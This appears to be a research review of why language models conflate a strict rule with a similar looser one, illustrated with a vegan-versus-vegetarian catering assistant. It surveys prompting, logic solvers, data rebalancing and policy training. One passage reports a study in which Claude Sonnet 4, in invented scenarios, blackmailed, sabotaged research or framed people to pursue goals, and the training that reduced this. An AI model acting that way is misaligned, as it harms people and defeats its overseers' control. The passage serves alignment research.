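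Models can trust their prompts and still do badly with rulebooks, because applying a rule takes more steps than repeating a statement. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the false sentence contained the answer, so the model only had to repeat a name. To judge an omelette by the vegan rule, the model has to recognise that the rule applies, work out the ingredients and combine the two. Small error rates also add up. A model that followed each rule 98% of the time would follow all the rules in a set of 16 about 72% of the time, and all the rules in a set of 33 about 51% of the time.

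Relying on the prompt doesn't help a model choose between two rules that are both in it. The basketball model had the text of both salary exceptions, so it could rely on that text over its memory and still pick the wrong one. The problem was different in Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, where some models reinterpreted a condition in the prompt to fit a puzzle they had memorized.

A tester could tell these problems apart by asking the model whether a vegan can eat an omelette, once with only the vegan rule in the prompt and once with both rules. If the model approves the omelette when the prompt contains only the vegan rule, its memory of the vegetarian rule may be overriding the written rule. If it approves the omelette only when the prompt contains both rules, it is probably confusing the two written rules.

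### Naming the rule and splitting the policy

A developer can state in the prompt which rule applies, so that the model doesn't have to choose. For example, the prompt might tell the assistant to use only the vegan rule, because the customer is vegan, and to ignore what vegetarians eat. Two results suggest that such an instruction could work: telling models which source to trust had a large effect, and MiniMax scored better when the prompt contained only relevant rules.

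None of these experiments tested whether also giving the model the reason for the rule helps. The closest evidence comes from *KLEAR*, in which explaining how to apply a piece of knowledge helped every model on the hardest questions.

The prompt can name the rule only if a person or another system can determine which rule applies. For example, an order form can record a customer's diet. In the basketball problem, someone would first have to compare the team's salaries with the cap, which is a large part of what the model was supposed to do.

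Another option is to let the model look up rules as it needs them. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DAR* on hard questions from DeonticBench. The method improved on the best earlier results in some cases, but weaker models often did worse on calculations while using far more tokens.

Adding worked examples to the prompt has similarly uneven effects. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one easy example raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the simplest tax problems from 32% to 64%, but lowered Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on the hardest basketball problems from 28% to 10%.

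Splitting a policy into single checks helps more clearly, but only for some policies. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with one question per rule and combined the answers afterwards. The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies. Each figure is the share of conversations for which the model identified exactly the rules that were broken.

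| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Safeguard, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Safeguard, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Single checks helped GPT-5.5 only where rules depended on one another. The prompt for each check already grouped the rule with the parts of the policy that affected it, so the model did not have to work out which exception belonged to which rule. Part of the gain therefore comes from this grouping rather than from asking fewer things at once. With independent rules there was nothing to group, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse. Under invented frameworks, the grouping did not help it understand the new concepts.

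In the dish example, the assistant could answer separate questions about whether a dish contains meat, fish, dairy, egg or honey. A few lines of ordinary code could then refuse the dish to a vegan if any answer was yes. Because none of the questions mentions a diet, the model can't confuse one diet with another. The disadvantage is that a policy with 29 rules needs 29 questions for every case.

Letting the model reason more also helps mainly with complicated policies. On a measure that forgives small errors, GPT-5.5 scored 14.5 points higher on invented frameworks at its highest reasoning setting than at its low setting. The gain was 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions, and scores changed little with independent rules.

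A form of splitting that takes less work is to turn a long document into a checklist once and reuse it. In *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model extracted a document's requirements, conditions, bans and exact terms into a fixed format. The model then answered questions with the checklist and the document in its prompt. Where possible, short programs checked its draft answer, and the model corrected the draft if they found at least two violations.

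On 1,899 tasks in which a single missed requirement counts as failure, the method raised the share that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, completed correctly from 15.4% to 21.4%. Removing only the checklist reduced that gain by 3.1 points, and removing only the correction step reduced it by 1.3. On questions about legal and regulatory rules, all four models gained 20 to 27 points, but the method lowered scores on open-ended tasks such as simulations. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

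The smallest of the four models gained only half a point overall, which is too little to distinguish from chance. A checklist is more text to read, and a weak model may not be able to use it. The extraction step can also conflate rules. If the model writes "no meat or fish" under the heading for vegans, every later answer will start from the wrong rule.

### Translating rules into logic

Developers can go further and have a separate program apply the rules instead of the language model. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate each policy once into logical rules. For each case, a language model then filled in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a *solver* (a program that derives conclusions from logical rules) worked out the answer.

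A correctly translated rule would make the solver reject every dish containing egg for every customer recorded as vegan. The system could treat a vegan as a vegetarian only if the translated rule was wrong or the language model recorded the customer as vegetarian.

Nair and colleagues used RuleArena's three problem sets and a set of workplace situations that models had to classify as safe or unsafe. The table shows accuracy first when a model read the whole policy and answered directly, then with the solver.

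| Model | Airline fees | Tax | Basketball | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38% → 100% | 7% → 31% | 25% → 48% | 95% → 96% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1% → 94% | 2% → 31% | 39% → 50% | 96% → 94% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1% → 97% | 0% → 31% | 27% → 49% | 96% → 97% |
| Granite-4.1 8B | 1% → 61% | 0% → 31% | 32% → 36% | 96% → 93% |

The gains are largest for airline fees, where the facts are simple measurements and the difficulty lies in combining them. The solver adds almost nothing for the workplace rules, which require judgment but little logic. To apply a ban on working under the influence of alcohol, for example, the language model still has to judge whether the situation fits the ban.

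All four models scored exactly 31% on tax, though the largest has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Such different models would be unlikely to make the same number of mistakes in recording facts. A shared cause is more plausible, probably gaps in the translated tax rules, since Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. Errors in the answer key could explain only a small part of the low scores, because Xiao and Cai found that 9% of RuleArena's tax answers were wrong.

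The basketball task remains difficult even with a solver. A solver with the right rules and facts cannot give a team the wrong salary exception, so the remaining errors must come from the translation, the recorded facts or the answer key. Confusion between similar rules may therefore explain only part of the low basketball scores.

The solver also made answers less sensitive to wording. When Nair and colleagues rephrased the questions or added distracting details, direct prompting solved none of the tax problems, while accuracy with the solver fell only to between 24% and 29%. For airline fees, the method used about a tenth as many tokens because the language model did not have to read the policy each time.

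Translation is less reliable when a model must write a new program for every case. In DeonticBench, Dou and colleagues compared models' direct answers with programs they wrote in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The models wrote the programs either from the rules alone or with solved examples in the prompt. The figures are for the hard questions.

| Model and task | Direct answer | Program | Program, with examples |
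|---|---|---|---|
| o3, baggage fees | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, baggage fees | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |
| o3, tax | 33.5% | 44.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tax | 41.2% | 21.9% | 21.6% |

With examples, programs were far more accurate than direct answers for baggage fees, but about half as accurate for tax. Both the baggage policy and the tax statute are the same in every case. An example can therefore show the model how to encode most of the baggage policy, but the tax statute is longer, and a case may depend on parts that the examples do not cover.

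Many of the errors came from programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, so a program can run even when the translation is wrong. If a single translation serves every case, a person can check it once before anyone relies on it. For example, if the vegetarian rule has ended up under the heading "vegan", the program will run without an error message, but entering a cheese omelette once for each diet will reveal the mistake.

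## Training on examples of the rare rule, or on the rule itself

A rule in the prompt has to be included every time the model is used, and company policies can be long. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts some at about 50,000 tokens. A developer can instead train the model to apply the rule without having it in the prompt, using more examples of the strict rule, the text of the rule, or both.

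### Which examples carry the signal

In the dish example, a model that ignores the vegan rule is wrong on 1% of its training cases. If the developer adds vegan requests until they make up half of the data, the same model is wrong on 10%. Doing so takes 9,000 extra vegan requests, but only 1,800 of them are for dairy dishes. The other 7,200 get the same verdict under both rules.

Adding only diagnostic cases takes much less data. Another 1,000 vegan requests for dairy dishes would also raise the error rate from ignoring the rule to 10%. But the correct verdict would then be "refuse" for 1,350 of the 1,500 vegan requests, and a model that refused all of them would be wrong on only 150 of 11,000 cases. To avoid replacing one shortcut with another, the developer should also add vegan requests for plant dishes.

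Diagnostic cases may also be missing because of how the data was recorded. Suppose the caterer trains the assistant on past orders, but staff usually turned down a vegan's request for cheese without writing it down. The log then has plenty of vegan requests, but hardly any that distinguish the two rules. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026) study such gaps in *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance*, using the example of bankruptcy records, where small failed firms are often missing while small surviving firms remain.

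They prove that such gaps shift the apparent odds of a refusal:

recorded log-odds = true log-odds + ln(chance of recording a refusal ÷ chance of recording an approval)

If the last term is the same for every kind of request, one correction fixes all of them. If staff recorded only one in 20 refusals of dairy to vegans but all other requests, the term is −3.0 for vegans' dairy dishes and zero elsewhere, so no single correction works. Hosseininasab and Shugan prove that nobody can recover the term from the records alone. Test cases taken from the same log have the same gap, so they would not reveal the problem.

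In experiments on tabular data with simulated gaps, standard corrections did worse than a method that divides the common class into regions and trains a separate classifier on each. The standard corrections did best when the rare class was thinned out evenly. The method a developer needs therefore depends on how the rare cases went missing, and finding that out may require collecting new cases.

### Correcting for rarity

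When new data are hard to get, a developer can make the existing rare examples count for more. Resampling shows them to the network more often. Loss weighting multiplies the penalty for getting them wrong by a weight, which *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes is often inversely proportional to the class's frequency. Logit adjustment changes the network's scores instead. In the version that *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) describes, the developer subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from the score for that class.

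With 19 vegetarian requests for each vegan one, resampling would show each vegan request 19 times as often, and loss weighting would multiply the penalty for errors on it by 19. Logit adjustment would add ln 19, or about 2.9, to the log-odds of "vegan", which cancels the frequency term in Bayes' rule. If a customer's wording is ten times more likely to come from a vegan, the estimated chance that the customer is vegan would rise from 34% to 91%.

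A tool that only balanced the total numbers of approvals and refusals would shift the log-odds by just 0.04, so the developer has to apply the correction specifically to the dairy dishes.

Even then, the correction has a price. These are the mistakes that the exemplar model would make on the 2,000 requests for dairy dishes, where D is again the distance that a difference in diet adds:

| | Wrong approvals, of 100 vegan requests | Wrong refusals, of 1,900 vegetarian requests |
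|---|---|---|
| D = 1, no correction | 87 | 36 |
| D = 1, log-odds of refusal raised by ln 19 | 27 | 511 |
| D = 5, no correction | 11 | 1 |
| D = 5, log-odds of refusal raised by ln 19 | 1 | 13 |

The correction makes the model less lenient but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. At D = 1, it prevents 60 wrong approvals but causes 475 wrong refusals, because the model starts applying the strict rule to vegetarians. That is a small net gain if a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, but a large loss if they are equally bad. At D = 5, the same correction does little harm.

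Experiments with real networks show the same tradeoff, though not for every correction. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six loss functions in networks that classify biological cells. Logit adjustment found more of the rare cells than ordinary training did, but it had the lowest precision of the six on them, meaning that a larger share of the cells it called rare were something else. Loss weighting improved on ordinary training in both respects, raising the share of rare cells found by 5.4 percentage points and precision by 3.1 points.

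Using two corrections at once can overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested resampling and logit adjustment on photographs in 100 classes, the most common of which had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Every network in the comparison also used the paper's own method of adding varied backgrounds. The figures are accuracies:

| Correction | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
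|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both gained 5 points on rare classes and lost 14 on common ones. Rare classes still did far worse than common ones, which suggests that the networks lacked information about rare classes and also gave them too little weight. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) explains that logit adjustment assumes a class looks the same in the test as in training, but a handful of examples may not cover the class's variety. If the only dairy dishes that vegans asked about in training were omelettes, extra weight on omelettes would not teach the assistant about brioche.

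Some developers use a language model to write more rare examples. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) warns that examples generated from a small set may not cover cases missing from that set. The paper's method and the alternatives compared with it all improved with more genuine rare examples.

### Adding contrast pairs

A contrast pair discourages both shortcuts. If every omelette appears once for a vegan and once for a vegetarian, a model that approves both and a model that refuses both are each wrong half the time. One half of a pair is less useful without the other. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments, adding the missing combination made networks behave more like rule learners than removing examples from the other side did, though both changes weakened the same misleading correlation. The caterer would therefore do better to add examples of omelettes for vegans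 than to delete examples of omelettes for vegetarians.

Recent tests of such pairs have mostly involved tasks other than applying rules, with mixed results. *CF-VLM* (2025) trained an image-text matching model on pictures in which an object, attribute or relationship had been changed. Accuracy rose as the number of altered examples per original went from one to four, then levelled off or fell slightly, but it was still higher with seven than with one.

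The quality of the pairs matters as much as their number. *Macro* (2026) trained classifiers for texts in several languages and added altered texts from three generators. One generator improved accuracy on both data sets, while another lowered it by 0.8% on one and 2.2% on the other. Ordinary training had already achieved most of the possible gain, so the altered texts could add little. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding altered texts in English alone generally made classifiers less robust, while adding them in every language worked noticeably better, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. A caterer who wrote contrast pairs only in English might see little benefit for customers who write in Arabic.

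A generated pair can easily have the wrong label. If a language model rewrites an example about a vegetarian's omelette to be about a vegan, and also replaces the eggs with egg substitute, the label "refuse" is no longer correct. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) guards against such errors by showing each pair to a second, independent model in both orders and keeping the pair only if the model's verdict stays the same.

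Adding near-copies of an example doesn't replace adding contrasting ones. *Contrast Matters* (2026) trained models on questions with solved examples in the prompt. When every training question had a paraphrase of itself among those examples, the models did well on new questions with a close match in the prompt and much worse on those without one. They had learned to rely on the match and had stored little in their weights. Mixing closely related examples with less related ones avoided this. That contrast was between related and unrelated examples, not between opposite verdicts, but the lesson for the caterer is similar, in that twenty rewordings of one vegan omelette add much less than twenty different examples would.

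### Repetitions, exceptions and reasons

A rule can appear in many forms in a language model's training text. A passage might state that vegetarians eat cheese, describe a vegetarian who does, mention someone who refused cheese, or explain that she refused it because she is vegan. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested how such differences affect what a model learns.

The researchers trained small transformers, each with 68 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories. They mixed in texts about two invented groups, the valins, who are poor, and the pezzdens, who are fast. These texts made up one in every 100 training samples for every model, so the models differed only in the form of the texts.

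To see what each model had learned, Mun and colleagues measured how strongly it expected the word "poor" or "fast" at the end of a sentence:

G = ln(probability of the expected word) − ln(probability of the model's most likely word)

A value of zero means that the model rated the expected word most likely, and lower values mean that it rated the word less likely. They then checked whether the values came in a sensible order. For example, a model should rate "fast" most likely for aeroplanes with strong engines, then for aeroplanes in general and red aeroplanes (about equally), then for aeroplanes with broken engines, and least likely for slow ones. Each neighbouring pair in this order is one test.

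| Training texts | Tests passed | Expected the feature at least as strongly for the whole group as with an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all forms, in random order | 51% | 62% |
| Mixture, from easy to hard | 49% | 46% |
| Contexts that strengthen or weaken the generalisation | 49% | 35% |
| Repetition of the bare generalisation | 47% | 90% |
| Individual members that fit it | 45% | 56% |
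| Exceptions without a reason | about 41% | 17% |

The random mixture did best overall, about 4 points ahead of repetition and 10 ahead of exceptions, but even its total is unimpressive because guessing would pass half the tests. Scores on individual tests varied far more than the totals. A model trained on repetition passed 90% of the tests in the last column, but a strengthening context raised its expectation in only 3% of tests, compared with 62% for the model trained on contexts. All the models were good at expecting the feature less when something weakened it (86% to 97%), but almost none could tell a weakened case from a contradicted one (1% to 13%).

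The model trained only on exceptions mostly did not apply the default. It started from scratch and saw only texts in which a valin was not poor, so it may never have learned the default. A model that already knew the common rule well could respond differently. In the dish example, the equivalent would be a model that had read only about people refusing cheese and so did not expect vegetarians to eat it, which is the strict rule applied too widely.

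There are other reasons for caution. The experiment used only two invented facts, and its margins of error come from successive snapshots of the same training runs, so they do not measure how much a fresh run would differ. Mun and colleagues also examined 12 existing models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were better at keeping a generalisation when an irrelevant detail appeared, but strengthening contexts affected them less. Models tended to learn a generalisation less flexibly when the training data often repeated it word for word, but the correlations were weak and mostly not significant.

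The results favour varied training text about the vegan rule, including sentences that connect the refusal to the diet. But neither invented fact was a rule about what is allowed, and Mun and colleagues did not vary how rare the texts were.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

If examples of the strict rule are exceptions to the common one, a learner might abandon the common rule once it has seen enough of them. The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact limit, the *Tolerance Principle*. Under this principle, a learner who has met N different items that a rule could apply to adopts the rule if at most N ÷ ln N of them are exceptions, and otherwise memorises the items one by one. For 16 items the limit is 5.8. In an experiment by Shi and Emond, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule from 16 sentences when five were exceptions, but not when six were.

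If all 10,000 requests count as different items, the limit is 1,086 exceptions. "Forbid meat" has 100 exceptions when 5% of the requests are vegan and 1,000 when half are, so the principle predicts that a learner would adopt the common rule in both cases. The learner would have to store the dairy dishes in vegan requests as exceptions, much as RULEX does.

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested whether a network has such a limit. They trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. Each training sentence consisted of three invented words followed by the same words in a different order. Most sentences swapped the first two words, and the exceptions swapped the last two. They then used new words to test whether the model assigned a higher probability to the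 usual order than to an order it had never seen. In a second experiment, the rule was that a string of 16 digits should start with 1 and not 0.

Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at Yang's limit in either experiment. Repetition also mattered, although under the principle only the number of different items should matter. Training ten times on 4,000 sentences gave about the same result as training four times on 10,000. BabyBERTa needed thousands of sentences to learn a word-order rule that infants learn from fewer than ten.

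A developer who adds vegan examples to a network's training data should therefore expect the common rule to weaken gradually, without a sudden switch at a particular number of examples. This gradual change is closer to the exemplar model than to RULEX. But nothing in these sentences showed when an exception would come, whereas the word "vegan" marks every diagnostic case. A network that can use this marker doesn't have to weaken the common rule. Friedman and colleagues measured how well the models learned the usual pattern, but not whether they learned when to depart from it.

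### Similar cases or written steps

Resampling, contrast pairs and varied texts all leave the network to work out the rule for itself. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that it may not do so even when it has almost every example. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to add two numbers between 0 and 99. When trained on a random 70% of the 10,000 possible sums, the model got all the others right.

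Hu and colleagues then removed a block of 441 sums, those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained the model on the rest. Although the model had trained on more than 95% of the sums, it failed on those in the middle of the block. It still got sums near the edges right, because the training data contained sums with nearly the same numbers. When the block was only about ten numbers wide, the failures disappeared. The same pattern appeared in four other tasks, including a word problem about chickens and rabbits, and it persisted in a larger model and with more data.

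Showing the intermediate steps changed the pattern without removing it. Models that had learned to add digit by digit could recombine steps they had seen but could not work out a new one. For example, they could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, because the second sum needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column and no training example contained that step.

The removed block is like a part of the strict rule that has no examples in the training data. If the data contained no vegan requests for dishes with egg, a model that relies on nearby examples would have only vegetarians' egg dishes to go by. Gray's transformers did recover a missing answer, but they had to make later predictions that depended on it, whereas nothing in the addition data penalised a wrong answer inside the block.

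Hu and colleagues' remedy was *rule-following fine-tuning* (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model). They put a short program for adding numbers in the prompt, then trained the model to quote each line as it used it and write down how the values changed. All the training sums used numbers of one to five digits. After only 100 such examples, GPT-3.5 added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Llama-2-7B, a smaller model, needed about 150,000 examples and reached 91.1% on nine-digit numbers. It scored less than 40% on similar sums when trained on digit-by-digit working without the rule.

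The models always chose the right line of the program, and most of the remaining errors came from carrying it out wrongly, for example by deleting two digits from a list instead of one. Choosing the right line would be the hard part for an assistant that conflates two rules, but the experiment could not test that because addition has only one rule. The program was also in the prompt during both training and testing, so Hu and colleagues taught the models to follow a written rule rather than remember one.

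In the dish example, the same training would teach the assistant to quote "vegans eat no dairy, eggs or honey" before checking the ingredients of a brioche. A developer could then also see one kind of conflation, in which the assistant quotes the vegetarian rule instead.

### Training on the text of a policy

Liu and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt. They generated artificial policies with nested conditions (if this, then that, unless something else), gave each one a code such as a policy number, and trained models to apply each policy given only its code. One version of the training used only worked examples, while the other began with text derived from the policy, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and scenarios that involved the difficult conditions.

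The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on the policy with the deepest nesting. Arrows show the change from 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples.

| Test | Policy in the prompt, no training | Examples only | Policy text, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 53% | 1% → 36% | 16% → 47% |
| Prompt changes part of the policy | 53% | 0% → 0% | 9% → 25% |
| Prompt replaces the policy | 53% | 1% → 0% | 7% → 5% |
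| Questions about the policy (score out of 100) | 76 | 0 → 0 | 59 → 13 |

Training on the text helped most when examples were scarce or conditions were complicated. Adding the text raised the score of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same policy from 0% to 36% with 1,000 examples, and from 52% to 85% with 30,000. With the simplest conditions and 30,000 examples, it added only one point, from 98% to 99%.

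These results do not cleanly separate the effect of training on the rule from the effect of training on examples. The text derived from the policy contained many worked scenarios, and the models that received it had more training overall. When Liu and colleagues left out the scenarios for difficult conditions, the score with 1,000 examples fell from 16% to 9%, so some of the benefit came from the additional examples in those scenarios. All the results are from single runs.

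The tests with a changed policy come closest to testing for conflation, because a rule in the prompt conflicts with one the model learned in training. Models trained only on examples failed almost every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training hard-codes solutions to particular tasks and does little to improve understanding. That would also explain why models that started with the policy text got worse at answering questions about it as they saw more examples. But Liu and colleagues report only success rates, so the failures may not all have come from applying the old policy. The changed policy also wasn't designed to be stricter than the original.

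A developer who expects the rules to change therefore has a reason to keep them in the prompt, where Qwen3-32B could follow a new version about as well as the old one. Training is better suited to a rule that will stay the same.

### Training on reasons and values

AI companies use related methods to train models on rules for how the models should behave. In *deliberative alignment*, a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. *STAR-1* (2025) applied this method using eight categories of harm, each with its own policy. Its pipeline assigns a request to one or more categories, then gives a reasoning model the matching policies and uses the resulting answers as training examples. If two categories had similar policies but one was stricter, confusing the two categories would produce training examples that apply the wrong policy.

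In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared training on examples with training on explanations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined such an opportunity lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, although the assistant's behaviour was the same in both sets.

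A set of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a set of reasoned transcripts 28 times its size. The smaller set's quality depended heavily on a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, a document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

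Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. The models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information presented as a conversation.

They think the original behaviour occurred because, where safety training had gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation resembles conflation, but the fallback it describes is a habit from fiction rather than a more permissive version of a rule the model had learned. The tests also contained no cases that a looser rule would allow and a stricter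 one would forbid.

Later training can weaken what a model learned from documents. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on texts that expressed compassion for animals. Further training to be helpful significantly weakened those values, while training on programming left them intact. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the constitution documents survived further training, but that training was meant to make the model less harmful, an aim it shared with the documents. A caterer who taught an assistant the vegan rule and then trained it to please customers would need to test again whether it followed the rule.

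### A strict and a loose rule side by side

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that differ only in strictness. People sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five levels of harm, from benign to extreme. A strict policy allows only benign content, a moderate one also allows the next level up, and a loose one also allows the next two levels. The strict and loose policies give different verdicts on a quarter of the items, and these are the diagnostic cases.

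Existing moderation models performed unevenly under the three policies, even after Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts fell from 83% under the strict policy to 67% under the loose one. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because F1 depends on how much content is forbidden. A model that blocked everything would score 66.7% under the strict policy, 54.5% under the moderate one and 40% under the loose one. LlamaGuard3 scored exactly 66.7% on prompts under the strict policy, and WildGuard's scores on responses under the strict and moderate policies also matched those of a model that blocked everything. Both models were probably blocking everything in those tests.

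Ding and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate harm from 0 to 100, with a written guide to the five levels. A stronger model used the guide to write explanations and scores for the training examples. To enforce a policy, a developer picks a threshold and blocks content that scores above it.

| Training | Average F1 on prompts | F1 under the worst policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" and "unsafe" labels only | 64% | 59% |
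| Scores made up from those labels | 65% | 52% |
| Scores and explanations based on the guide, adjusted to fit the labels | 78% | 72% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 82% | 78% |

Most of the gain came with the written guide. Scores made up from the labels added almost nothing, so a numerical scale did not help by itself. But the guide also included information the labels lacked about how harmful each item was, so the comparison does not show that text teaches a rule better than equally informative examples would.

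The same method would work for the vegetarian and vegan rules. Dishes could score 0 for plants only, 1 for dairy and 2 for meat. Ordinary code would then reject any dish that scores 2 if the diner is vegetarian, and any dish that scores above 0 if the diner is vegan. A gluten-free diet doesn't fit on the same scale, because it forbids plain bread and allows steak.

Ding and colleagues did not make one policy rarer than another, and their baseline models learned from only one set of labels, so no common rule competed with a rare one. Liu and colleagues varied how complicated the rules were, and Kutasov and colleagues varied whether the examples came with reasons. None of these studies took a strict rule that resembles a more familiar, looser one and compared training on examples of it with training on the written rule.

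This comparison would not need a large model. A researcher could train copies of one model on equal amounts of text, giving one copy more vegan requests, another contrast pairs and a third the vegan rule with an explanation. In the rest of the data, vegetarian requests would remain 19 times as common as vegan ones. Testing how each copy handles omelettes for both vegans and vegetarians would show whether it had learned the difference or had only become more inclined to refuse.
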